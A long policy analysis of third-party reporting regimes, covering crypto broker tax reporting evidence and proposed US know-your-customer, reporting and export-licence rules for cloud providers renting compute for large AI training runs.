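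Under the treaties, a government had to ask about a particular person, and each treaty closed only one route for tax evasion. The Common Reporting Standard (CRS) addressed both weaknesses by requiring banks in about a hundred countries to report foreign customers' accounts every year, and governments to exchange the reports automatically. *Cross-Border Tax Evasion After the Common Reporting Standard* (Casi, Spengel and Stage, 2020) found that the CRS reduced foreign residents' deposits in havens by about 11.5%. It also found signs that some money moved to the United States, which had not joined.

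Deposit totals can't show whether the owners then paid their taxes. *Taxing Capital in a Globalized World* (Boas, Johannesen and colleagues, 2024) used Danish records on individual taxpayers and found that compliance on offshore wealth improved after automatic exchange began.

Both deposit studies use differences in when and where the rules took effect, so they support causal claims about deposits, provided the timing was unrelated to other reasons for moving money. Tracing where the money went is harder, because the data don't show whether a deposit that leaves Switzerland and one that appears elsewhere belong to the same person. Still, the studies together make a good case for wide coverage, since a few treaties mostly moved the money, while a scheme that covered nearly all the havens also seems to have got people to pay tax.

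### From Danish exchanges to foreign ones

Crypto customers can change exchanges more easily than depositors can change tax havens. They open an account online and send the coins over, or sell them and send the money.

To see whether Danes did this, Boas and Barake used international transfers handled by Denmark's five largest banks. The tax agency had used a secret list of keywords and account numbers to identify transfers linked to crypto. Boas and Barake compared 835 people who had used both Danish and foreign exchanges before the order with 8,733 who had used only foreign ones. They counted a person as active abroad in any quarter with at least one such transfer.

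In an average quarter before the order, 11.1% of the first group were active abroad and 15.3% traded on a Danish exchange. The order raised the share active abroad by about 5 percentage points. This was a 45.8% increase, and it equaled 32.7% of the share that had traded on a Danish exchange.

These 835 people already had foreign accounts and could move easily, so Boas and Barake treat 32.7% as an upper bound for Danish-exchange customers in general. For a lower bound, they assume that nobody else moved. Since the 835 accounted for 11.3% of trading on Danish exchanges, the lower bound is 3.7%. A government deciding whether to impose such a duty might reasonably choose differently at 3.7% than at 32.7%.

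The "increase" attributed to the order is the difference between two declines. Interest in crypto had cooled, and both groups used foreign exchanges less after the order than in the last quarter of 2018. By the study's estimates, activity fell by about 71% among people who had used only foreign exchanges and by about 26% among those who had used both. The groups had moved in parallel before January 2019 and diverged soon afterwards, which supports a causal reading, but anything else that made the second group keep its foreign accounts would produce the same result.

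The timing is consistent with deliberate avoidance. The rise in foreign activity was statistically significant two quarters after the announcement, but the rise in declared gains took until 2020. Investors who wanted secrecy seem to have acted sooner than those who decided to declare.

An investor who withdrew her coins to a self-hosted wallet, or started using a decentralised exchange, would not appear in this measure unless she also sent money to a foreign exchange. Boas and Barake leave such displacement to future research. They cite a 2021 Danish survey in which about 20% of crypto transactions took place outside centralised exchanges, and a worldwide estimate of 14% for 2025. Those figures show how much trading happens outside centralised exchanges, but not how much of it moved there to avoid reporting. Even a rising share could mean that decentralised exchanges had become cheaper or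 easier to use.

The yearly totals that exchanges will report under CARF could help fill this gap. If transfers to unrecognised addresses rise sharply when reporting begins, and rise most among customers with large untaxed gains, that would be good evidence of displacement. But researchers will have no earlier reports to compare the first ones with, so they would also need the exchanges' own records from before the rules took effect.

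Traders can also respond legally. Meling and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Cong and others, which found that American investors sold more of their losing coins to offset their gains as tax scrutiny increased. Broker reporting can make tax returns more accurate without raising much revenue from these investors.

### The bill for brokers

In T.D. 10000, Treasury estimated that its rule for custodial brokers would affect 13 to 16 million customers and between 600 and 9,500 brokers. Using the midpoint of 5,050 brokers, it assumed about nine minutes of work per customer each year, or about 425 hours for the average broker and about 2.1 million hours for the industry. Treasury valued the time at a little under $30,000 per broker and expected setting up the systems to cost several times the annual amount.

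A range of 600 to 9,500 suggests that Treasury did not know well whom it was regulating. The average isn't much use either, because it describes neither an exchange with millions of customers nor a company with a few dozen kiosks. Most of the exchange's cost is software it builds once, while the kiosk company may have to buy a service from another firm.

Treasury expected T.D. 10021, the rule on DeFi front-ends, to affect up to 875 brokers and 2.6 million taxpayers. At nine minutes per customer, reporting would have taken about 390,000 hours a year. Brokers would have averaged roughly 3,000 customers each, almost the same as custodians, but many front-ends would have had to collect names for the first time, so nine minutes seems too low, at least for the first year.

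The custodial rule still looks cheap next to the revenue Congress expected. Brokers' annual running costs are less than $150 million, while Congress's tax committee forecast that the 2021 changes would raise $28 billion, an average of $2.8 billion a year. Even a quarter of that revenue would cover the brokers' running costs several times over. This comparison makes the rule look a little better than it is, because the forecast included other measures and the costs exclude IRS spending on following up the forms. The Norwegian results suggest that, without follow-up, many people will not change their behavior.

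Reporting also burdens customers, for example when a form has no basis and they have to track down old purchase records. Once forms include basis, they should save many people this work, a benefit that Treasury's hours do not include.

### The Coinbase breach

Reporting also requires firms to hold information that criminals want. In May 2025, Coinbase, the largest US exchange, disclosed that criminals had bribed customer-support workers outside the United States to copy customers' records. The company told Maine's attorney general that the breach affected 69,461 people and had begun in December 2024.

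The thieves got Coinbase customers' names, home addresses, phone numbers, the last four digits of their Social Security numbers, images of passports and driving licences, and account balances and transaction histories. They did not get passwords or private keys, so they couldn't take the coins directly. They wanted the records to pose as Coinbase and trick customers into sending their coins. They also demanded $20 million from Coinbase to keep quiet. Coinbase refused and offered the same sum as a reward for information. It promised to repay customers who had been tricked, and estimated its total costs at $180 million to $400 million.

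At the upper end, that is more than twice what Treasury expected all custodial brokers together to spend on reporting in a normal year. Treasury's estimate of hours does not account for breaches, and perhaps it could not have.

But Coinbase held this information mainly because it needed customers' names for anti-money-laundering checks and their balances to run their accounts. The tax reporting duty had barely begun, and even without that duty Coinbase would still have held most of the stolen files. The duty adds fairly little to the risk, through the blockchain addresses and taxpayer numbers that exchanges must keep.

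T.D. 10021 would probably have added more risk per customer than the custodial rule, because front-end providers that had never asked for names would have had to build customer records from scratch.

Firms outside the reporting system also lose data. A 2020 breach at Ledger, which sells devices for storing one's own keys, exposed the names and postal addresses of about 270,000 customers, which the company had needed to ship the devices.

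### Wages, bank interest and crypto

The evidence that people rarely cheat on wages and bank interest reported by a third party is about as strong as tax research gets. Audits in Denmark and estimates in the United States agree, and there is a plausible explanation. But researchers have not isolated how much of the honesty comes from the report alone. In Norway, the tax administration uses reports from employers and banks to fill in most domestic income before the taxpayer sees the return, so a worker who wants to hide her wages has to delete a number the government already knows. During the years Meling and colleagues studied, investors could hide crypto just by leaving a box empty.

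That difference makes the Norwegian result weaker evidence against broker reporting than it first appears. Neither Norway nor Denmark had a reporting system for crypto like the one for wages. Their tax agencies got crypto data in bulk through subpoenas, sometimes years after the sales. Danish exchanges did not systematically record taxpayer numbers before 2019, so the Danish agency had to match many customers by name, birth date and address. People may have doubted, with some reason, that the agency would ever check them.

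The only good causal estimates for crypto are one of compliance and one of displacement, both from the same disclosure order in one small country. They show that bulk disclosure by exchanges makes some people declare more and others trade abroad. Neither estimate measures the effect of an annual form that includes cost basis, or how many people would switch to self-custody to avoid it.

Better evidence may come fairly soon. Norwegian exchanges and custodians have had to report customers' transactions since January 2026, according to Digital Watch. In the United States, *Who Reports Cryptocurrency to the IRS?* (Hoopes, Menzer and Wilde, 2025) describes who declared crypto before the new forms existed. Its data cover more than 1.3 billion returns and point to substantial underreporting, according to TCU Neeley School of Business (2026). The start date for basis reporting also allows a useful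 comparison. If a customer sells one bitcoin that she bought through her broker in December 2025 and another that she bought there in January 2026, the broker has to report the basis only for the second. If people declare noticeably larger gains on the later purchases, after allowing for what the coins cost, the IRS will have its first direct measure of how much the lack of basis reporting lowered declared gains.

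## Cloud providers as the reporting point for AI training

Economists could study broker reporting because tax agencies had already collected the data. There is no such evidence for AI training in the United States, where the government proposed reporting by cloud providers in 2024 but does not appear to have finalised the rule. The case for reporting by cloud providers therefore depends mostly on what they can see and how well a rule could use that information.

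### A know-your-customer scheme for compute

After Microsoft called for know-your-customer checks in AI, Egan and Heim (2023) worked out a scheme in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*. They started from a gap in US export controls, which restricted sales of advanced chips to China but did not stop Chinese companies from renting the same chips through the cloud. US cloud providers had no duty to verify their customers' identities.

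Egan and Heim opposed a ban on such rentals. Nobody can recall an exported chip, but a cloud provider knows how much computing power each customer uses and can cut it off at any time. They wanted providers to scrutinize the few customers who use enough compute to train a leading model. They suggested a starting threshold of roughly the compute used to train GPT-4, which cost an estimated $50 million, so that only firms able to afford the checks would face them.

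A provider would identify any customer above the threshold and its directors and owners, check those details against government registries, and ask in general terms what the compute was for. If a customer's compute needs were unclear at the start, the provider would count the customer's chip-hours and set warnings at, for example, 50% and 80% of the threshold. Egan and Heim expected few borderline cases, because most customers use either far less than the threshold or far more. Orders large enough to reach the threshold also usually go through a sales team, so the provider knows about them in advance.

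Under this scheme, providers would report only customers that matched a "high-risk" profile. Some of the suggested criteria are easy to apply, such as being on the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive certain US technology. Others require judgement, such as "strong links to a country of concern" or an unclear source of funding. Another of these, requesting much more compute than current leading models need, would probably flag the best-known US developers every time they scaled up. Relying on such judgements creates the same difficulty as reports of suspicion. Requiring a report on every training run above the threshold would mostly avoid it.

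A year later, Heim and colleagues came closer to that when they suggested that regulators might require reports on large training runs themselves. They also separated two roles for providers that Egan and Heim had mostly treated together. A record-keeper only stores what it already collects, while a verifier compares what a customer has declared with what the machines did. For example, if a developer says that it trained several small models rather than one large one, the provider can check whether the developer's usage is consistent with that.

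Even when developers report their own training runs, cloud providers' figures are useful for verifying those reports, just as the IRS can compare a broker's tax form with the customer's return. Heim and colleagues wanted providers to support this verification for US customers as well as foreign ones.

### What a provider can see

A cloud provider's most reliable information is its billing records, because a customer can hardly falsify the number of chips and hours billed. The provider also knows how it connected the machines, which shows whether they could have worked on the same job. For maintenance, providers commonly measure power use and the traffic between machines, and some also record how busy each chip is.

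Cloud providers know less about who their customers are than crypto exchanges do, because anti-money-laundering rules already require exchanges to verify their customers. A cloud provider holds a name, a billing address, payment details and the internet addresses from which the customer logs in, but Heim and colleagues warn that a customer can fake much of this.

A provider can tell whether a customer is training a model or running a finished one by looking for patterns in computing and network use. In 2024, Heim and colleagues expected a large training run to keep tens of thousands of chips busy at a fairly constant rate, with the chips exchanging data regularly and sending little traffic to the internet. They cite research in which software used technical data from the machines to recognise AI workloads across ten types of model with 95% accuracy.

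That figure comes from tidier conditions than a commercial data centre would offer. The researchers generated most of the test data themselves, and nobody in the tests had a reason to hide anything. Even a 5% error rate causes trouble when reportable training runs are rare. If a provider has 1,000 large workloads, 10 of them reportable, and wrongly flags 5% of the rest, it will have about 50 false alarms and at most 10 correct flags. Heim and colleagues therefore suggest asking customers what they are doing, using the software to check the answers, and following up the doubtful cases.

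The patterns also change with the technology. Developers now do part of their training through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from the results. During the attempts, the chips run the model much as they would for paying users, so this training may be harder to distinguish from ordinary use.

Without access to the customer's code and data, a provider can't tell whether a model is being trained on medical records or computer viruses, how the developer intends to use it, or what it will be able to do. Cloud contracts generally forbid providers from inspecting this material without permission, and customers with valuable trade secrets would object strongly to an inspection.

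Some chips support confidential computing, which processes data in a protected area that the provider cannot look into and can produce a signed statement about what happened there. A developer might use such a statement to prove that it ran a certain safety test without revealing anything else. In 2024, Heim and colleagues considered these techniques promising but not yet validated in commercial use. For now, a provider can report the size, dates and location of a run from its own knowledge, but if it must report the model's purpose or capabilities, it mostly has to pass on what the customer says.

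### A run of 10^26 operations

The threshold in US proposals has usually been 10^26 operations. Take the H100, a widely used AI chip from Nvidia with a peak speed of about 9.9 × 10^14 operations per second in a number format common in training. At 40% utilisation, the run needs

10^26 ÷ (9.9 × 10^14 × 0.4) ≈ 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds

or about 70 million chip-hours. Ninety days have 2,160 hours, so the developer needs some 32,500 chips for that long. At an assumed price of $2 per chip-hour, the bill is $140 million. No provider could overlook such an order.

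It is harder to say whether the order crosses the threshold. Seventy million chip-hours amount to 10^26 operations at 40% utilisation but only 7.5 × 10^25 at 30%, and the invoice is the same in both cases. Heim and colleagues estimate that a run of this size needs about 60,000 H100s for 90 days at 34% utilisation. Most of the difference from 32,500 comes from the lower speed they assume per chip, and only a small part from the lower utilisation. A rule that sets a threshold in operations therefore also needs to specify how to count them, or two honest providers could reach different answers about the same customer.

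Customers also don't use all their rented compute for training itself. Egan and Heim note that developers experiment and restart, so a project may use two to four times as much compute as the training itself. A customer that has used 10^26 operations may have trained a model with only a quarter to a half of that. The provider's total is an upper limit on training compute, which is good enough for deciding whom to question but a poor basis for finding that someone broke a rule.

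### Splitting the run

The bigger difficulty is a developer that divides its run between providers, as some bank customers divide their cash deposits to stay below $10,000. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers look at the rate of computing as well as the total. If a customer has enough chips to reach the threshold in a normal training period, the provider can treat it as a possible large run even if it leaves halfway. Here is how the two tests would handle the same 70 million chip-hours, if the rate test applied to anyone renting 32,500 chips or more:

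| Arrangement | Operations each provider sees | Test of the total | Test of the rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| One provider, 32,500 chips for 90 days | 10^26 | Caught | Caught |
| Two providers in turn, 32,500 chips for 45 days each | 5 × 10^25 | Missed | Caught |
| Two providers at once, 16,250 chips for 90 days each | 5 × 10^25 | Missed | Missed |
| Four providers in turn, 8,125 chips for 90 days each | 2.5 × 10^25 | Missed | Missed |

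When a developer trains one model on two providers' chips at once, the sites have to exchange data throughout the run. Providers meter traffic in and out of their clusters, so they might notice this exchange. Moving a training run from one provider to the next leaves much less of a trace, because the developer just saves the state of the training, copies it across and carries on. For a model with a trillion parameters, that might mean moving about 14 terabytes once, which takes a few hours on a fast connection.

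A training run that uses four providers in turn takes a year, and competitors will have moved ahead by the time it ends. That would deter a company racing to release the best model, but perhaps not a government laboratory that only wants a good one. Regulators could lower the rate threshold to 8,000 chips, but they would then receive reports on many more customers who are not splitting runs across providers.

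The other remedy is for providers to share information about their customers. Egan and Heim would like them to do this, but US antitrust law may restrict such sharing between competitors. They find some reassurance in an official statement that well-designed sharing of information on cyber threats was unlikely to raise antitrust concerns. They also mention private set intersection, a technique that lets two firms find the customers they have in common without revealing the others.

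That works only if the developer uses the same name with each provider. A developer could hide by setting up several companies. Egan and Heim hoped that a new federal duty on companies to disclose their owners would make this harder, but in March 2025 FinCEN exempted companies formed in the United States, so providers would have to identify those companies' owners on their own.

An authority that received reports from all the providers could add up a customer's compute without competitors having to share data with each other. The reporting threshold would need to be well below 10^26 operations, because otherwise a customer could split its training between providers and stay under the threshold at each one. Stablecoin reporting to the IRS has a similar gap, because a customer can stay under the annual threshold by using a second broker.

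### Two executive orders and one proposal

The US Department of Commerce tried to put these ideas into a rule with its IaaS proposal, *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024). The proposal implemented two presidential orders with rather different aims.

President Trump issued Executive Order 13984 on 19 January 2021 to address foreign hackers who rented US servers, attacked from them and moved to new ones before investigators could find out who they were. The order told the Commerce Department to propose rules requiring US cloud providers to verify the identity of their foreign customers.

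In October 2023, President Biden issued Executive Order 14110, which directed the Commerce Department to require cloud providers to report whenever a foreign person used their services to train a large AI model that could help with malicious cyber activity. The order also extended the identity checks to foreign firms that resell US cloud services.

The identification half of the proposal covers far more than AI. It applies to almost any rented processing, storage or networking, including free trials, so it would cover a foreign student with a small server for her website as well as a company with 32,500 chips. Providers would need a written programme for collecting each foreign customer's name, address, email address, telephone number, means of payment and the IP addresses used to access the account. For companies, they would also have to identify anyone who exercised substantial control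 or owned at least 25%. Providers could choose how to verify identities, as long as their methods gave them a reasonable belief that they knew who the customer was.

US customers would be exempt from the checks, but a provider can't know who is foreign without asking every customer. The proposal therefore required providers to use reasonable diligence when a customer claimed to be American. Providers would keep the records for two years after the account was closed or last used, while crypto brokers must keep blockchain addresses for seven.

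A US provider would have to ensure that its foreign resellers ran similar programmes. If the department asked for a copy of a reseller's programme, the provider would have ten days to produce it. If the provider knew that a reseller had failed to fix problems, it would have to end the relationship within 30 days. The provider would therefore have to supervise its resellers, though its only power over them would be to stop selling to them.

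When an earlier notice was opened for comment in 2021, some commenters objected that malicious actors would know how to evade identity checks, and others that foreign customers would move to foreign providers. Heim and colleagues limited their argument to the compute used for the most advanced AI, where a few large companies are involved and the burden is easier to justify. They did not defend the general identity checks.

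### Reports on foreign training runs

The second half of the proposal is a true reporting duty. A provider would have to tell the department about any transaction with a foreign person that "results or could result" in the training of a covered model, within 15 days of the transaction or of learning about it. A foreign reseller would report to its US provider, which would have to pass the report on within 30 days of the transaction. Since these periods could start when the parties signed the contract, the government might learn of a training run before it began.

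The proposal gives four examples of reportable transactions. In the simplest, a foreign company signs an agreement to train a large model on a US provider's machines. In the second, a US cloud company invests in a foreign developer and pays partly in computing credits, with reason to believe that the developer will use them to train such a model. In the third, a model that at first seemed too small to report turns out to be larger after training has started. In the fourth, a US company trains a model for a foreign client on machines housed in someone else's building, and the duty to report falls on the company that does the training, not on the building's owner. As with crypto brokers, the duty falls on the firm that deals with the customer and is likely to know what the deal is for.

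Each report would identify the customer and its owners and give the estimated number of operations, the expected start and end dates, and the type of chip. A provider could supply most of that from its own files. But the report would also have to describe the measures protecting the model's weights and any unauthorised access to weights or source code in the previous four years. If the customer holds the weights, only the customer knows this. The provider, which only rents out the hardware, would have to send the customer a questionnaire and certify to the government that the answers were true.

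The proposal left the definition of a covered model to technical conditions that the Department of Commerce planned to publish separately and update as the technology changed. Until then, a model counted under Executive Order 14110's interim test if its training took more than 10^26 operations on a single very large cluster. A training run split between providers might well have escaped this test. Critics also doubt that compute is a good measure of danger.

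A US developer could train the same model on the same machines without any report from its provider. Executive Order 14110 instead required such developers to report on themselves, under a different statute. The duties were divided this way because the IaaS proposal relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA), which lets a president regulate dealings with foreigners during a declared emergency but gives little power over dealings between Americans.

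### What it means to know

A provider would have to report only if it had "knowledge" of a covered transaction. The proposal took the definition of knowledge from export control law, where it includes being aware of a high probability that something is true. The government can infer such awareness if a firm consciously disregards the facts or deliberately avoids them.

A provider that rents 32,500 connected H100s to a foreign company for 90 days could not plausibly claim to be unaware of a covered transaction. If the company instead rents 5,000 chips for two months, it may be training a smaller model, running one for its users, or doing the first part of a larger job that it will continue elsewhere. In that case, the provider probably does not know of a covered transaction, and nothing in the definition requires it to ask for an explanation.

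This standard falls between two that Treasury considered for crypto. It is broader than an actual-knowledge test, because a provider can't protect itself by refusing to look at the evidence. It is narrower than the 2023 proposal's "position to know" standard, which covered firms that could have asked their customers for information, even if they had no reason for suspicion.

To keep providers from being too passive, the proposal would also have required them to complete a form, updated every year, describing their procedures and tools for detecting large training runs. A provider with none would have had to say so in writing. The Department of Commerce also asked for comments on whether certain warning signs should create a presumption that a customer was training a covered model. A short list of such signs, with numbers of chips and hours, would probably have helped providers more than the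 general definition.

### Exemptions and penalties

A provider could apply for an exemption from the identification programme if it had a good system for detecting and stopping abuse of its services. The department would consider whether the provider cooperated with law enforcement and took part in a consortium for detecting malicious activity. The exemption did not cover the reports on AI training, so an exempt provider could stop verifying a student with a small server but would still have to name a foreign company behind a large training run. That seems sensible, since the largest customers are few and the government has the most interest in them.

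Besides requiring reports, the proposal would have let the department forbid or restrict accounts for particular foreigners, or for customers in a whole country, if it found that they used US cloud services for malicious cyber activity. That power did not cover a foreign customer who was only training a powerful model. The government would have learned of the training run but could not have used this rule to make the provider stop it.

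The maximum civil penalty was the greater of $250,000, adjusted for inflation, and twice the value of the transaction. For the $140 million order above, that would be $280 million. Wilful violations could bring a fine of up to $1 million and, for individuals, up to 20 years in prison.

Large maximum penalties do little if nobody expects to pay them. Egan and Heim point out that US banks largely ignored their reporting duties under the Bank Secrecy Act from 1972 to 1985, when regulators did not enforce them. Reports rose sharply after the Bank of Boston was fined $500,000, a small sum for a bank. Some customers also began trying harder to avoid being reported.

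### After January 2025

President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025 but left his own 2021 order in place. The department appears to have neither finalised nor formally withdrawn the IaaS proposal.

The revoked order was the basis for the training reports, the explicit instructions on foreign resellers and the interim definition of a large model. The general identity checks are still supported by the 2021 executive order. If the department finalised only what that order clearly supports, it would keep the identity checks, which affect the most customers and have the least to do with AI. It could try to base the training reports on the 2021 order too, as a measure against hacking, but a provider that challenged them would have a good argument that the order does not mention AI models. A new executive order would be a safer basis for the reports.

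### The Stored Communications Act

The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), a US civil liberties group, argued that the proposal conflicted with the Stored Communications Act of 1986, an objection that a new executive order would not remove. The Act covers companies that offer storage or processing services to the public, a description that closely matches renting out servers. It forbids them from knowingly giving customers' records to the government unless an exception applies.

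Congress passed the Act partly because the Constitution gives little protection to records held by third parties, as the Supreme Court had decided for bank customers in *Miller*. Under the Act, investigators can get a customer's name, address, login times and means of payment with a subpoena, but need a court order or a warrant for more. The identifying details in the IaaS proposal closely resemble those available by subpoena. So there is little conflict with the Act if a provider merely collects these details and waits for a subpoena, but a conflict arises if it must send them to the government without being asked.

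The federal law on the privacy of bank records has an exception that lets banks make reports required by other federal laws and rules. The Stored Communications Act has no general exception of this kind, but it has a specific one for reports of child sexual abuse material. This suggests that Congress knew how to write an exception when it wanted a reporting duty.

The government has several possible replies. IEEPA lets the president require reports on the foreign transactions it covers, but it dates from 1977, and a court might prefer the Act, which is later and more specific. A better reply may be that the Act allows disclosure with the customer's consent, which providers could write into their contracts. A company negotiating a $140 million order has lawyers to read the terms and could hardly claim not to know them. Consent is less convincing for the student, who has to accept the website's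 terms, but nobody would be reporting her for training a large model. Finally, a provider that serves a single developer under a private agreement may not be offering its services "to the public", and the Act would then not apply.

None of these replies is certain to succeed. Congress could settle the matter with a short amendment adding an exception for large training runs, but there is not yet a final rule that needs one.

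Foreign customers also worry that the US government would receive the reports. Heim and colleagues note that Europe's highest court twice struck down arrangements for sending personal data to the United States because they did not protect Europeans' privacy well enough. Data about companies has less legal protection than data about people, so reports on a few large developers should cause fewer difficulties than identity checks on everyone. For customers in allied countries, Heim and colleagues suggest that providers could report to the customer's own government, which would share some of the information with the US government.

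### California's bill

In 2024 the California legislature passed SB 1047, an AI safety bill that included duties for operators of large computing clusters. The duties applied when a customer used enough compute to train a covered model, which generally meant one that took more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million to train. The bill required the operator to establish the customer's identity, means of payment and business purpose, and to assess whether the customer intended to train such a model. The operator also had to be able to shut down the customer's use promptly.

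The bill covered both US and foreign customers, because a state legislature does not depend on a president's emergency powers over foreign dealings. It would have required cluster operators to keep their records for seven years and give them to the state's attorney general on request, but not to file reports. This would have avoided most of the conflict with the Stored Communications Act, though the attorney general might still have needed a subpoena. But the state would have had to know which operator to ask, so it would probably have learned little about a training run until something had gone wrong.

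SB 1047 defined a computing cluster as connected machines with a maximum capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second. At the H100 speed used above, that is about 100,000 chips, so an operator with 32,500 could train a covered model in 90 days and still fall outside the definition. But the bill did not say which number format to use when measuring capacity, and H100s are several times faster in less precise formats, so 32,500 of them might meet the threshold.

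Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. His main objection was that it singled out models by their size and cost rather than by the risk of their uses. That objection had little to do with the bill's duties for cluster operators, but California did not revive those duties in SB 53, the AI safety law it enacted a year later. SB 53 imposes reporting duties on the developers of large models and no duties on the firms that rent them chips.

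## Following rented compute to the end customer

A company in China can use advanced US chips without being a customer of the data centre that houses them. *Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026) cites a New York Times report that the firm Speedmatrix operated Nvidia chips on behalf of Alibaba at a data centre in Johor, Malaysia. In such an arrangement, a data centre that checks only its direct customer may identify the intermediary but not the company using the chips.

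A look-through duty requires a firm to find out about its customers' customers as well. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls for the US Commerce Department, introduced one for AI chips in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), or the Remote Access Rule. BIS released the rule on 16 November 2026, and it took effect on publication on 19 November. Unlike the IaaS proposal, which would have made cloud providers report foreign training runs, the rule mainly requires licences, and most of the customer information it calls for passes between companies.

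### Why renting chips was not exporting them

US export controls apply to items such as chips, programs and technical documents. Guidance from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), quoted in WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), put computing services such as rented compute outside the regulations because the provider "is not shipping or transmitting any commodity, software, or technology to the user".

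In October 2023 BIS issued a rule requiring a licence for advanced chips going anywhere in the world "to or for" a company whose headquarters, or whose ultimate parent's headquarters, are in Macau or a country under a US arms embargo, such as China, Russia or Iran ("restricted companies" below). The rule took effect that November. Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023) explained that it would stop restricted companies from getting chips through foreign subsidiaries. The rule did not expressly mention rentals, so a Chinese company that could not buy the chips still appeared free to rent time on them in another country.

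Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand suddenly joined the leading importers of advanced US AI chips, according to National Law Review (2026). The Tech Portal's *After Nvidia turmoil, US starts policing who can log in* (2026) reports that one big buyer, Megaspeed, a Singapore company with data centres in Malaysia, bought more than $4.8 billion of Nvidia chips over two years. Megaspeed rents computing power to Chinese companies. It is also suspected of diverting chips into China, which it denies.

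The Biden administration had tried a much broader solution in January 2025, days before President Biden left office. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule. It would have required licences for advanced chips worldwide, with terms that depended on which of several tiers a country was in, and it added controls on the weights of some AI models. Industry and allied governments protested, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. BIS then went 18 months without a replacement.

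The Remote Access Rule formally rescinds the AI Diffusion Rule, including its country tiers and its controls on model weights. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that BIS kept its worldwide jurisdiction over certain foreign-made chips, without which the new rule would be much easier to avoid.

### A threshold of 758 chips

The central provision is section 744.24 of the export regulations. A supplier needs a licence to send advanced chips or servers to a data centre if it knows that the data centre gives, or will give, restricted companies access to more than 12,000,000 "aggregate TPP". Total processing performance (TPP) is a chip's peak speed multiplied by the length of the numbers it works with:

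TPP = peak speed in trillions of operations per second × bits per number

An H100 does about 989.5 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 989.5 × 16, or 15,832. A chip that runs twice as fast on 8-bit numbers has the same TPP in both formats, so TPP avoids the ambiguity in California's definition of a computing cluster. Aggregate TPP is the sum over all the chips, so it takes 758 H100s to reach 12,000,000. National Law Review calculates that 334 of Nvidia's newer B200s are enough, which is five of the 72-chip cabinets Nvidia sells.

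At 40% utilisation, 758 H100s running for a year (31.5 million seconds) perform

758 × 9.895 × 10^14 × 0.4 × 3.15 × 10^7 ≈ 9.5 × 10^24 operations

That is close to 10^25, a tenth of the 10^26 threshold in earlier US proposals. A developer with only these chips would need more than ten years to reach 10^26. Reaching it in 90 days would take 32,500 chips, 43 times the new limit. The AI Diffusion Rule would have let a customer receive 26,900,000 TPP a year without a licence, more than twice the new limit.

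BIS describes the threshold as enough computing power to train or run advanced models. It will also catch many restricted companies that are far from training a leading model. A licence requirement reduces this problem because BIS can approve harmless cases, but someone has to apply for each one.

The test measures capacity, regardless of how long the chips are used. A company that rents 800 H100s for a week therefore seems to exceed the threshold, while one that rents 700 for three years does not, although the latter could perform about 2.6 × 10^25 operations. A threshold on total operations (FLOP) would reverse these results. Capacity is still the more practical measure for a chip seller, because the seller knows what it shipped but not how long anyone will run it.

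### Splitting capacity between sites

The threshold applies to a single data centre or to "linked data centres", which share resources and workloads so that they operate as a whole. A digital connection is enough to link them. An operator with 400 H100s in Johor and 400 in Jakarta can't treat them as two small facilities if one customer uses them as a pool.

The definition works less well against a customer that rents 700 chips from each of ten unrelated operators. If the customer trains one model on all the chips at once, the traffic between the sites may make them count as linked, though each operator would see only its own side of that traffic. If the customer runs ten separate jobs, the sites probably aren't linked. BIS will not receive reports that would let it add up the 7,000 chips.

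Even at one site, it can be unclear how much computing power counts toward the limit. Suppose three unrelated Chinese companies each rent 300 H100s in the same building. Each has access to about 4.7 million TPP, well below the limit, but together they have 14.2 million. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) finds the rule unclear on whether the operator must add these amounts together, and advises operators to document whatever method they choose.

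### Owners and customers further down

A restricted company remains restricted even if it rents through a subsidiary in Singapore, because the rule is based on where the ultimate parent is headquartered. The customer checks must also cover direct or indirect "ownership or control" by anyone in a restricted country, which BIS says will prevent avoidance through restructurings and spin-offs.

The two standards do not quite match. If a Chinese investor owns 30% of a Singapore start-up, the checks should reveal it, but the investor is not obviously the start-up's ultimate parent. Law firms have already described the result differently, which matters to a data-centre operator considering a five-year lease. Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) includes companies that Chinese entities own or control among those whose access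 requires a licence. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) is more cautious, describing an expansive reading of "ultimate parent" that seems to include control.

The rule also applies to compute that an unrestricted customer uses on a restricted company's behalf. BIS explains in the preamble that a licence is necessary if the supplier knows the customer is training models for a restricted company, taking part in such training, or providing models to such a company. Training models for a restricted company is the obvious way around a rule about direct customers, but providing models is a much broader category. Suppose a Singapore start-up rents 2,000 H100s, runs a customer-service model on them, and sells access to shops in a dozen countries. If a large Chinese retailer signs up, the data centre has to work out how much of the start-up's compute serves that retailer. The start-up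 may never have measured this, and the data centre has no contract with the retailer.

Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer expects operators to renegotiate contracts to get this information, and their customers to do the same with their own customers. Such clauses give the data centre a right to ask, and perhaps someone to sue, but don't let it see who is using the model.

### When the data centre will not answer

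The IaaS proposal would have left a provider free not to ask about an order that was large but not suspicious. The Remote Access Rule uses the same export-law definition of "knowledge", but a note in the new rule removes most of this freedom. Before selling chips to a foreign data centre, the supplier must get enough information about the operator's own know-your-customer checks, and be able to show it to BIS. If the operator won't or can't provide it, the law presumes that the supplier knows of a prohibited use. The supplier must then resolve the doubt or get a licence before it ships.

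This makes good use of a chokepoint in the chip supply. A regulator in Washington has little hold over an operator in Johor, but the operator needs more chips, and few companies make them. The supplier has a reason to press for answers because it bears the risk if the operator doesn't give them.

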